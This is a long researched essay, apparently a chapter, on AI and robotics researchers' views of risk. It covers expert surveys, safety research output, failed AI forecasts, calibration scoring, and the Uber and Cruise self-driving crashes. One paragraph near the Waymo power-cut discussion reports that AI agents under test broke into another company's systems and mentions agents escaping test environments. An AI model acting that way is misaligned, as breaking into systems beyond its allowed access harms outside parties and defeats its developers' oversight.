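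AI researchers often think other people's fears come from ignorance. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Roboticists say much the same about policymakers. Respondents could believe this and still see a 5% chance of extinction if they thought the public worries about the wrong things, but the belief also gives them a reason not to listen to the public's concerns.

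Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by two MIT groups with 272 specialists in AI, policy and other fields. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. After three rounds, the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

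This sounds more alarming than AI Impacts' results, but the panel was judging a much broader category. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so it could fall far short of extinction. When the panel members each named their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, just ahead of the concentration of power.

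The ranking changes again when researchers answer an open question. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio compares this result with AI Impacts' figures. The survey had a response rate of 4%, and AI Impacts criticises it for reporting no effort to reduce bias. The two results can both be right, because a researcher may believe that AI poses an existential risk and still be more concerned about something else.

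### What researchers write about

The papers that AI researchers publish are more direct evidence of their concern about risk than their answers to a questionnaire. *Automating Ambiguity* reports that only two of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers mentioned a possible negative impact. Abeba Birhane and colleagues chose the papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. They also coded the values that each paper expressed, and found that authors usually praised their work for its performance, efficiency or novelty.

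Influential papers matter because other researchers copy them, but they often describe general methods, and it is hard to say what harm might come from a faster way to train a network. Their authors could also expect no reward from reviewers for discussing harm. The count is therefore better evidence of the field's customs than of what researchers believed.

NeurIPS tried to change those customs in 2020 by becoming the first of these conferences to require a statement from authors on the broader impact of their work. Ethics advisers also reviewed some submissions, and Zhang and colleagues note that the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which asks authors, among many other things, whether they have discussed potential negative effects on society.

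A checklist reminds authors of the question but also lets them dismiss it easily by answering that it does not apply. The robotics engineers in Sorenson's study treated ethics similarly, as something to tick off. But readers can learn little about an author's priorities from a compulsory statement, and reviewers have no agreed way to tell a careful paragraph from a hasty one. The four rejections are stronger evidence of concern, because the conference turned down papers it might otherwise have published.

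Counting research that is mainly about safety avoids some of these problems. To do this, researchers have to choose a collection of papers, define safety, and sort the papers, usually with software that analyzes titles and abstracts. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety.

How much AI research counts as safety research depends heavily on the definition. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a small circle of non-profit organisations that mainly fear existential risk has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety". Their definition would exclude a paper on making a medical scanner's software more reliable, but the definition given to Zhang's respondents would include it. The 68% of respondents who wanted more safety research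 and the count that found it in 2% of papers may therefore have relied on different definitions.

Such counts also miss work that companies never publish. A laboratory might employ a hundred people to test its models for dangerous abilities and publish one paper or none. But some papers that use safety terms are mainly about making a product more useful, and software that sorts papers by their abstracts cannot easily separate them from safety research.

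As with robotics papers on social impact, the number of AI safety papers can rise while their share of all papers hardly changes. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted the papers accepted by five large AI conferences and found that the total grew from about 2,445 in 2017 to nearly 19,800 in 2025. If safety had made up 2% of the papers in both years, the number of safety papers would still have grown from about 49 to 396.

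### Borrowing from aviation and medicine

Practitioners can also attend to risk without publishing anything, by looking for hazards in the products they build. Factory robotics, aviation and medicine each have a method for this. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners in industry about how they managed social and ethical risks. The practitioners' methods were disjointed and varied from place to place.

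Rismani and colleagues then asked for first reactions to two established techniques. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a system part by part, list how each part could fail, and rate how serious, likely and easy to notice each failure would be. System-theoretic process analysis starts instead from who or what controls each part of the system, and can find dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, applicants are harmed if a bank's software correctly marks some loan applications as uncertain but staff have so little time that they reject all of those applications.

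The practitioners thought that these techniques could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to use in such a fast-moving industry. The objection has some force, because an aircraft design stays the same for years while a company may change its AI model every few weeks, and each change could invalidate the analysis. But engineers under commercial pressure would object to any slow precaution in the same way. Rismani's group later applied both techniques to developing text-to-image software and found hazards outside the model itself. This shows that the analysis is possible, though companies may not be willing to pay for it.

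### Why so few work on it

Specialisation is the most charitable explanation for why most researchers are concerned about safety but few work on it. A surgeon may want more research into antibiotics without giving up surgery to do it. If the respondents who wanted safety to have a higher priority would all be satisfied with its share of papers rising from 2% to 5%, nearly all of them could continue their present work.

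AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests that many researchers reason in this way. Respondents read a summary of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an advanced AI system do what people want and not merely what they literally ask for. 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on something else. They may have sensibly judged that there was little chance of progress, or they may have been leaving a hard problem to somebody else, as the engineers in Sorenson's study left the welfare of operators to the customer.

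Some researchers who would like to change subject cannot easily do so. *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranks 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, lists a shortage of people with the necessary technical skills among the obstacles to progress. Doctoral students are also limited by funding, since they usually work on whatever their supervisor's grant pays for. These constraints excuse students more than supervisors, and they hardly excuse a company that decides whom to hire and train.

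Division of labour also works only if somebody acts on what the specialists find. A safety researcher can show that a model is dangerous, but other people decide whether to release it. Employees of AI companies who have publicly warned about their employers evidently doubt that the people making these decisions will listen.

The answers about the pace of progress are harder to explain innocently. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear that a slowdown would help their rivals. Only about a third preferred slower progress. Some of the others may have been thinking of the diseases that AI could help to cure, and they could consistently want both faster progress and more safety research. But safety research would then have to grow faster than a field whose main conferences published eight times as many papers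 in 2025 as in 2017.

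## Do researchers overestimate their machines?

Nobody can yet check AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but the dates in many older forecasts of when machines would master some task have passed. The best-known of these forecasts were far too early. More recently, experts have underestimated progress in software. We can't tell from these forecasts whether developers know how often their own machines will fail, which matters more for safety.

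### Kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the mistakes that psychologists call "overconfidence" into three kinds. Overestimation means rating one's own performance or chance of success too highly. Overplacement means wrongly believing oneself better than others. Overprecision means being too certain. For example, when psychologists ask questions such as how long the Nile is, and ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers, fewer than half of the ranges do.

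If a roboticist expects her robot to pick up 95 objects out of 100 and it picks up 80, she has overestimated it. If she also thinks it would outperform a rival's robot that is actually better, she has overplaced it. If she was sure the result would fall between 94 and 96, she was also overprecise.

These mistakes need not go together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance and yet believe that they did worse than others. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain. A student might expect to score five out of ten on a quiz. The quiz is hard, and everyone, including her, scores two. She senses that she did badly but knows that this feeling could be wrong, so she guesses that she scored three. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, at four.

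Building a robot that works in any home is very difficult. If its developers judge themselves and their competitors the way Moore and Healy's participants did on hard quizzes, they will overrate their own machine and overrate their competitors' machines even more, which would give them a reason to hurry. But quizzes are weak evidence about companies, and Moore and Healy did not study engineers.

### How to score a forecast

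Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose an engineer makes 20 forecasts about her robots, each with 90% confidence, and 12 come true. If she were well calibrated, about 18 would have. She was right 60% of the time, so her confidence exceeded her accuracy by 30 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each forecast really had a 90% chance of coming true and none depended on the others, a result this bad or worse would happen in only about one in 2,400 sets of 20 forecasts.

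The Brier score combines all of the forecasts into one number. For each forecast, one takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. One then squares these differences and averages them. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 1. The engineer's score is

[12 × (0.9 − 1)² + 8 × (0.9 − 0)²] / 20 = (0.12 + 6.48) / 20 = 0.33

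She would have done better to say 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. If she had said 60% every time, she would have scored 0.24. Her overconfidence accounts for the 0.09 difference between 0.33 and 0.24, which is the square of her 30-point gap. The other 0.24 arises because she couldn't tell in advance which forecasts would fail, a problem that even a perfectly calibrated engineer can have.

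Few people who make public forecasts about robots or AI give a probability, so critics can calculate a Brier score for hardly any of these forecasts. For most, they can check only whether the event happened by the predicted date.

### The founders of AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made some of the field's most famous early forecasts in a speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech.

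Chess is the easiest of these forecasts to check. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the speech. The following year, a philosopher asked Simon for a reference to the prediction. In their exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. He added, "Some people never seem to learn", so he may have been partly joking. Computers did master chess, but not within the ten years he had forecast.

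In 1960 Simon predicted, wrongly, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. This defence is a little generous, because Simon was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people would keep the jobs in which machines outdo them by the least, even if machines could do every job. He was more perceptive about which jobs would last, naming work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services.

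Other early researchers revised their predicted dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied making this notorious forecast, and the quotation may not be genuine, as the article contained plain errors, including the name "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing. But Minsky had also made an optimistic forecast in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

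Writers looking for examples of hype seldom quote the cautious forecasts from the same years. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work as partners for 15 years before machines could think alone, but that the period could also be 10 years or 500. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take five to 500 years. McCarthy's range avoided false precision but was too wide to be of much use for planning.

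The best evidence about ordinary researchers of the time comes from a 1972 survey, also described by Muehlhauser, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Of those who answered, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, thought they would take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. The survey did not measure how sure the respondents were, so it cannot show whether they were overprecise.

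### Counting the predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to 1950. They attributed 62 of these to experts, of whom 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Such a date is convenient for a researcher because it is close enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that a failed forecast would not embarrass them during their career. Non-experts chose the same range about as often, in 13 of 33 forecasts (39%).

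Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. They also tested the theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake, which AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The data didn't record whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the forecast relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, so five people, including Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

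Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Of those who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as broadly capable as a person, 54% predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups are small, but the order makes sense, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to devote a career to it. AI Impacts thinks this self-selection may make experts' predicted dates decades too early.

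Armstrong and Sotala gave another reason to distrust recent forecasts. Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed, and because their waiting times had much the same spread as those in the whole collection, Armstrong and Sotala inferred that the newer forecasts probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies the flaw in this inference. A forecast made in 1990 that AI was ten years away has had time to fail, but one that put it 50 years away has not. Failed forecasts are therefore shorter than average, even if the longer ones turn out to be just as bad.

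AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* covers 65 forecasts, after the removal of duplicates and other unsuitable entries. The median forecast put AI 30 years away, and all six forecasts from before 1980 put it closer than that. This would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if early forecasters were no more optimistic than later ones. The pattern is much weaker after 1980, and forecasts from before and after 2000 look alike.

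People who made public statements also tended to give earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. The difference was very roughly a decade, though it appeared in only about half of the comparisons. People have more reason to announce a surprising date, and journalists have more reason to print one.

Even after these corrections, the experts' forecasts are poor. Their dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years, so many will be badly wrong whenever it arrives. Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason for this in their review of research on expertise. Experts judge best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody has had such feedback on the arrival of human-level AI.

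### Promises about driverless cars

Executives' promises about driverless cars are easier to test because most were for the near future. Brooks, who began building humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992 and has founded several robot companies, keeps a chart of 20 such predictions from about 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 were due and none had come true, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

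The executives were all betting on the same technology, and when it proved harder than they expected, they were all wrong together. Their failures were therefore not independent, which makes 18 out of 18 less bad than it looks beside the imaginary engineer's eight out of 20.

Brooks also applies a strict standard. By the end of 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, was carrying passengers in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. He does not count its cars as fully driverless, because remote staff can give a car instructions when its software cannot resolve a situation, and Waymo pays gig workers for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. That standard is fair for promises of cars that would need no human help. A passenger who only wanted a taxi without a driver might say that the technology arrived several years late.

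Promises with specific deadlines continued long after the early ones had failed. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was saying that Tesla would double its fleet, which had started at 30, and the cars still carried a safety monitor in the front seat. An error that large, over less than three months, is hard to attribute to the difficulty of predicting research.

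Promises like these are weak evidence of what researchers believe. Executives often make them while raising money or selling a product. Brooks writes that many people paid for Tesla's self-driving software because they expected their car would soon be able to earn money as a taxi. An executive may be stating a target he hopes his staff will meet, or a date he doesn't believe.

Even if developers were honest, many of their published predictions would fail. Suppose 100 developers privately expect a product at various times over the next 20 years. The few who expect it within three years are the most likely to start a company, attract investors and appear in the news. Anyone who later collected the published dates would conclude that the whole group had been wildly optimistic. More cautious statements get less attention. At a humanoid robot summit in 2025, for example, one start-up founder after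 another tried to dampen expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Brooks quotes.

### A roboticist's scorecard

Brooks also reviews his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has assessed them every January since. In most he said that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and in some that it would happen "by" one. He believes many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time, but in January 2026 he judged that he had been "a little too optimistic".

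| What Brooks forecast in 2018 | His date | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop anywhere within an area | Not before 2032 | Waymo's service looked like this by 2025, with remote human help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| AI's "next big thing" after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
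| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None shown |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | None shown |
| Robot that helps older people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks's latest review, appeared in the summer of 2026. In it he settles seven more forecasts and leaves 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. Waymo planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would need five times as many a year later. Brooks is very probably right, but his judgement is itself a forecast, because he marked the prediction correct 18 months early.

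The scoring also favours pessimists. A forecast that something won't happen before 2028 counts as correct if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Brooks gives no probabilities, so his forecasts cannot receive a Brier score. He also runs Robust.AI, whose warehouse robots work without remote operators, so he has a commercial reason to stress that Waymo's cars depend on such operators. His record is still more useful than most because he published his dates in advance, left them unchanged and admits specific mistakes.

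An experienced roboticist can be too optimistic about some machines and too pessimistic about others. One expected more progress on home robots than engineers have made, but something very like the driverless taxi service he predicted appeared about eight years before the earliest date he gave.

### When experts expect too little

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. For example, the median expert forecast a 2026 score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on an earlier set of problems.

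The comparison is not exact, because the earlier problems may have been easier. The experts also underestimated the score, which may or may not have involved overprecision. An expert who predicted 14% but thought 40% was quite possible had little reason to be surprised. One who was nearly certain the score would stay below 20% was as poorly calibrated as someone too sure of a high score.

Over the same period, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved their median date for "weakly general" AI later. On 26 July 2026 it stood at August 2028. The two results can both be right, because the Metaculus question requires a single system to pass several different tests, and one persistent weakness can delay the date however quickly the system improves at programming. The question is still open, so nobody can yet say whether the forecasters were right to push the date back. The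 wording of a question can move experts' dates by decades, so a shift of a year or so is weak evidence either way.

### Late robots and early software?

Physical robots may arrive later than people expect, and software earlier. The home robots missing from Brooks's table fit this pattern, as do the programming scores. Simon also expected rough physical work to be among the last jobs machines would take over.

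The pattern has exceptions. In 2018 Brooks thought that, from 2023, laboratories might have a conversational program that could keep track of a long relationship with a user. In January 2026 he judged this too optimistic, because language models still lacked a suitable memory. He also failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase the launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. A rocket is as physical as any robot, but SpaceX had already made it work, and the remaining task was to launch it more often.

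Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between two kinds of progress fits these cases better. People can forecast progress fairly well when it comes from "grind", which means putting more money and labour into a known method. Progress that needs a new insight is harder to forecast, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Brooks believes that robot hands as capable as human ones need new hardware and a better way to sense and control force. If he is right, nobody can predict with much confidence when they will arrive, and that applies to his own forecast that the hands in real use will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036.

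People also measure success differently in the two fields. A benchmark gives a model a fixed list of problems and counts the correct answers. A home robot has to cope with stairs and clutter in a house its developers have never seen. A fairer comparison would be a programming agent working unaided for a year in a disorganised office, and it might look much less advanced than its test scores suggest.

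### Misjudging whether a machine is safe

Developers can misjudge when a machine will be ready without misjudging how safe it is, and vice versa. If a company promises a robotaxi for 2020 and launches it in 2024, the delay hurts nobody, and four more years of testing may have made the car safer. It is much more dangerous to launch on time in the false belief that the car can recognise every pedestrian. The many late driverless cars therefore do not prove that their engineers thought them safer than they were. The two mistakes are connected mainly through pressure, because a manager who has promised investors a date has a reason to accept weaker evidence of safety as that date approaches.

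Underestimating how often a system will fail is the dangerous mistake, but there is almost no direct evidence on whether researchers make it. No published study appears to have asked roboticists or AI developers to estimate the probability that their own systems would fail, and then compared their estimates with the failures that followed. Companies may hold such records, since engineers routinely estimate failure rates for safety assessments, but outsiders can't see the estimates to check them. There is good evidence that some public promises about dates were overconfident, but whether researchers are overconfident about safety is largely untested.

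Research on expertise gives some idea of what a study would find. A technician who sees a robot arm drop parts every day gets constant feedback and should learn to predict how many it will drop tomorrow. Serious accidents are rare, so the same technician gets almost no feedback about them. Years without an accident can make anyone feel sure of a machine, but they are weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think.

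One of Brooks's own robots shows how little operating experience alone can establish about safety. A Sawyer, a factory robot made by his former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours when its owner in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. Suppose it never had a dangerous failure in that time. By a standard statistical rule, if nothing goes wrong in *n* hours, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. For this robot, that limit is about one dangerous failure every 11,700 hours. The 2011 factory standard required a rate below one per million hours. Demonstrating that from experience alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 85 such robots with equally long, failure-free records. Engineers therefore have to rely on analysis and tests of individual parts, and their confidence is justified only if the assumptions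 behind these are sound.

One event can cause many failures at once, although people often assume that failures happen separately. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many sent requests at once that some had to wait, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

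A developer could predict the average need for help perfectly and still have too few helpers for a surge like this. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of advice every two hours. On an ordinary day, about eight helpers are busy at any moment, so a staff of 20 seems generous. If 200 cars call at once, the last of them waits about ten minutes. Waymo said that it had introduced the checks out of caution and would now give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could proceed "more decisively". Brooks suspects that Waymo had too few people and is removing a safety feature to solve the problem. Whether the change is wise depends on how often the cars would have been wrong without a human check, which Waymo has the data to work out.

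Underestimating a machine can also be dangerous. Developers who expect little progress may start work on security, tests for dangerous abilities and emergency plans too late. A laboratory that thinks an AI agent is too weak to escape from a test environment has little reason to make that environment secure. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. A cautious developer would prepare for a machine that is more capable than the median forecast and less reliable than its engineers expect.

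## What do self-driving car crashes show about safety culture?

Self-driving car crashes are better documented than accidents involving any other kind of robot. When one kills somebody in the United States, federal investigators can collect the car's sensor data, interview the people who built and supervised it, and publish what they find. Their reports often include a company's reasons for its decisions, which helps readers distinguish mistakes from choices to put faster development ahead of safety. The investigators also assess safety culture, meaning an organisation's shared habits of noticing, reporting and acting on danger.

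The most fully documented crash involved a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

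### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat, when the software first detected Herzberg about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Expected no conflict with the car's path |
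| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between the two previous predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
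| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it ignored the earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that had just appeared. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

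These look like errors of judgement by engineers, and the NTSB accepted that identifying objects is hard for any such system. But other people at Uber knew about the hazard of jaywalkers, which the software did not anticipate. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

A long run of uneventful trips may have made the gap seem unimportant. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even if nobody had been hurt, that record would have shown with 95% confidence only that the death rate was no worse than about one per 190,000 miles. The rate on American roads is about one per 80 million miles.

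### Why the car did not brake

Uber's car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for a way round it. The operator was supposed to take over if necessary, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow down gradually.

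Uber said it had introduced the delay because of false alarms. This was a reasonable concern, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause a crash behind it. But false alarms do not explain why the car should brake gently even after the software had confirmed that it was about to hit something.

A rough calculation shows what this cost. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to

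√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. In practice Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up would have kept the speed at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash Uber abolished the delay and made this limit four times as high, which would have brought the figure down to about 23 mph. An impact at that speed is much easier to survive than one at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with these systems working, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

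Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for switching the systems off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from the two computers. The companies had solved both problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash. Uber could have waited for these fixes before testing on public roads, so testing without the systems was at least partly a choice of speed over safety.

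### One operator instead of two

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

It also concluded that Uber had failed to plan for automation complacency, the well-known tendency of people who supervise machines to stop paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Supervisors become less likely to notice a failure as the system improves. Uber's engineers knew the software was unfinished and relied on the operator to compensate for it, so they may have been more overconfident about her than about the car.

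Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

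This is the clearest case in the report of a company choosing speed over safety. Managers may not have seen it that way, because the second person's official job was to take notes. But they had good reason to think operators needed company or supervision. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last three months of 2017.

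### How investigators judge a safety culture

The NTSB defines safety culture partly in terms of values and attitudes. Investigators cannot observe these directly, so they look for things a careful organisation would have, such as a safety plan, people with the authority and experience to carry it out, and records of checks on whether staff follow the rules.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety on top of his other duties and lacked experience in safety management. The division applied its drug-testing policy only occasionally and did not test the operator even after the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs had affected her, but saw the failure to test her as a sign of how the division treated its own rules. The agency concluded that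 poor risk assessment, weak supervision and the failure to deal with complacency were "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

This sort of verdict is easy to reach in hindsight. Investigators would probably find a neglected policy at any young technology company after a death, and the NTSB did not apply the same tests to Uber's competitors. Uber's lack of a safety department is harder to dismiss, because anyone could have noticed it before the crash.

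Government did little to make anyone examine the companies' safety. Federal regulators had invited companies to write assessments of their own safety, but neither required these assessments nor evaluated them. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. Uber had moved test cars there from San Francisco in December 2016, after it refused to apply for a California testing permit and the state revoked the cars' registrations. The permit cost very little, so the move is strong evidence that Uber objected to outside supervision.

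After the crash Uber stopped testing for nine months. It then restored the second operator, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and created a safety department led by people with long experience in safety management. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and confined its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. These changes took a good deal of time and money, but they are evidence of concern for safety only after a death, when the company had much more to lose by carrying on as before.

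### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise had kept two operators in its test cars when Uber cut down to one, but it was later carrying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also struck her and stopped. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved out of the way of traffic, a manoeuvre that was meant to reduce danger but made her injuries worse. Cruise later explained that the car had moved because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

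The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the crash, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The robotaxi's sensors registered that the other car had hit the woman, but the robotaxi slowed only slightly before hitting her itself. The dragging was a design error. The published accounts give no sign that an engineer had seen the problem and decided to ignore it.

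Cruise's treatment of regulators is more damning. Staff showed several agencies a video of the crash. They knew that the car had dragged the woman, but technical problems kept the video from playing properly, CarExpert reported. According to Electrek (2024), Cruise blamed its internet connection because regulators received only part of the 45-second recording. The staff could have told the officials about the dragging, but they relied on the video to show it.

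Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and criticised an "us-versus-them" attitude to regulators (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). They found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024). But Cruise was paying for the lawyers' report, and the finding became more doubtful in November 2024, when Cruise acknowledged in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

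Cruise paid a $500,000 fine under that agreement, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. California hurt Cruise far more by suspending its driverless permit 22 days after the crash. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

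The people who dealt with regulators included executives, lawyers and public-affairs staff. General Motors blamed poor leadership, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). We can therefore learn a lot about the company from the cover-up, but little about the attitudes of the roboticists who wrote its software.

### Waymo's record
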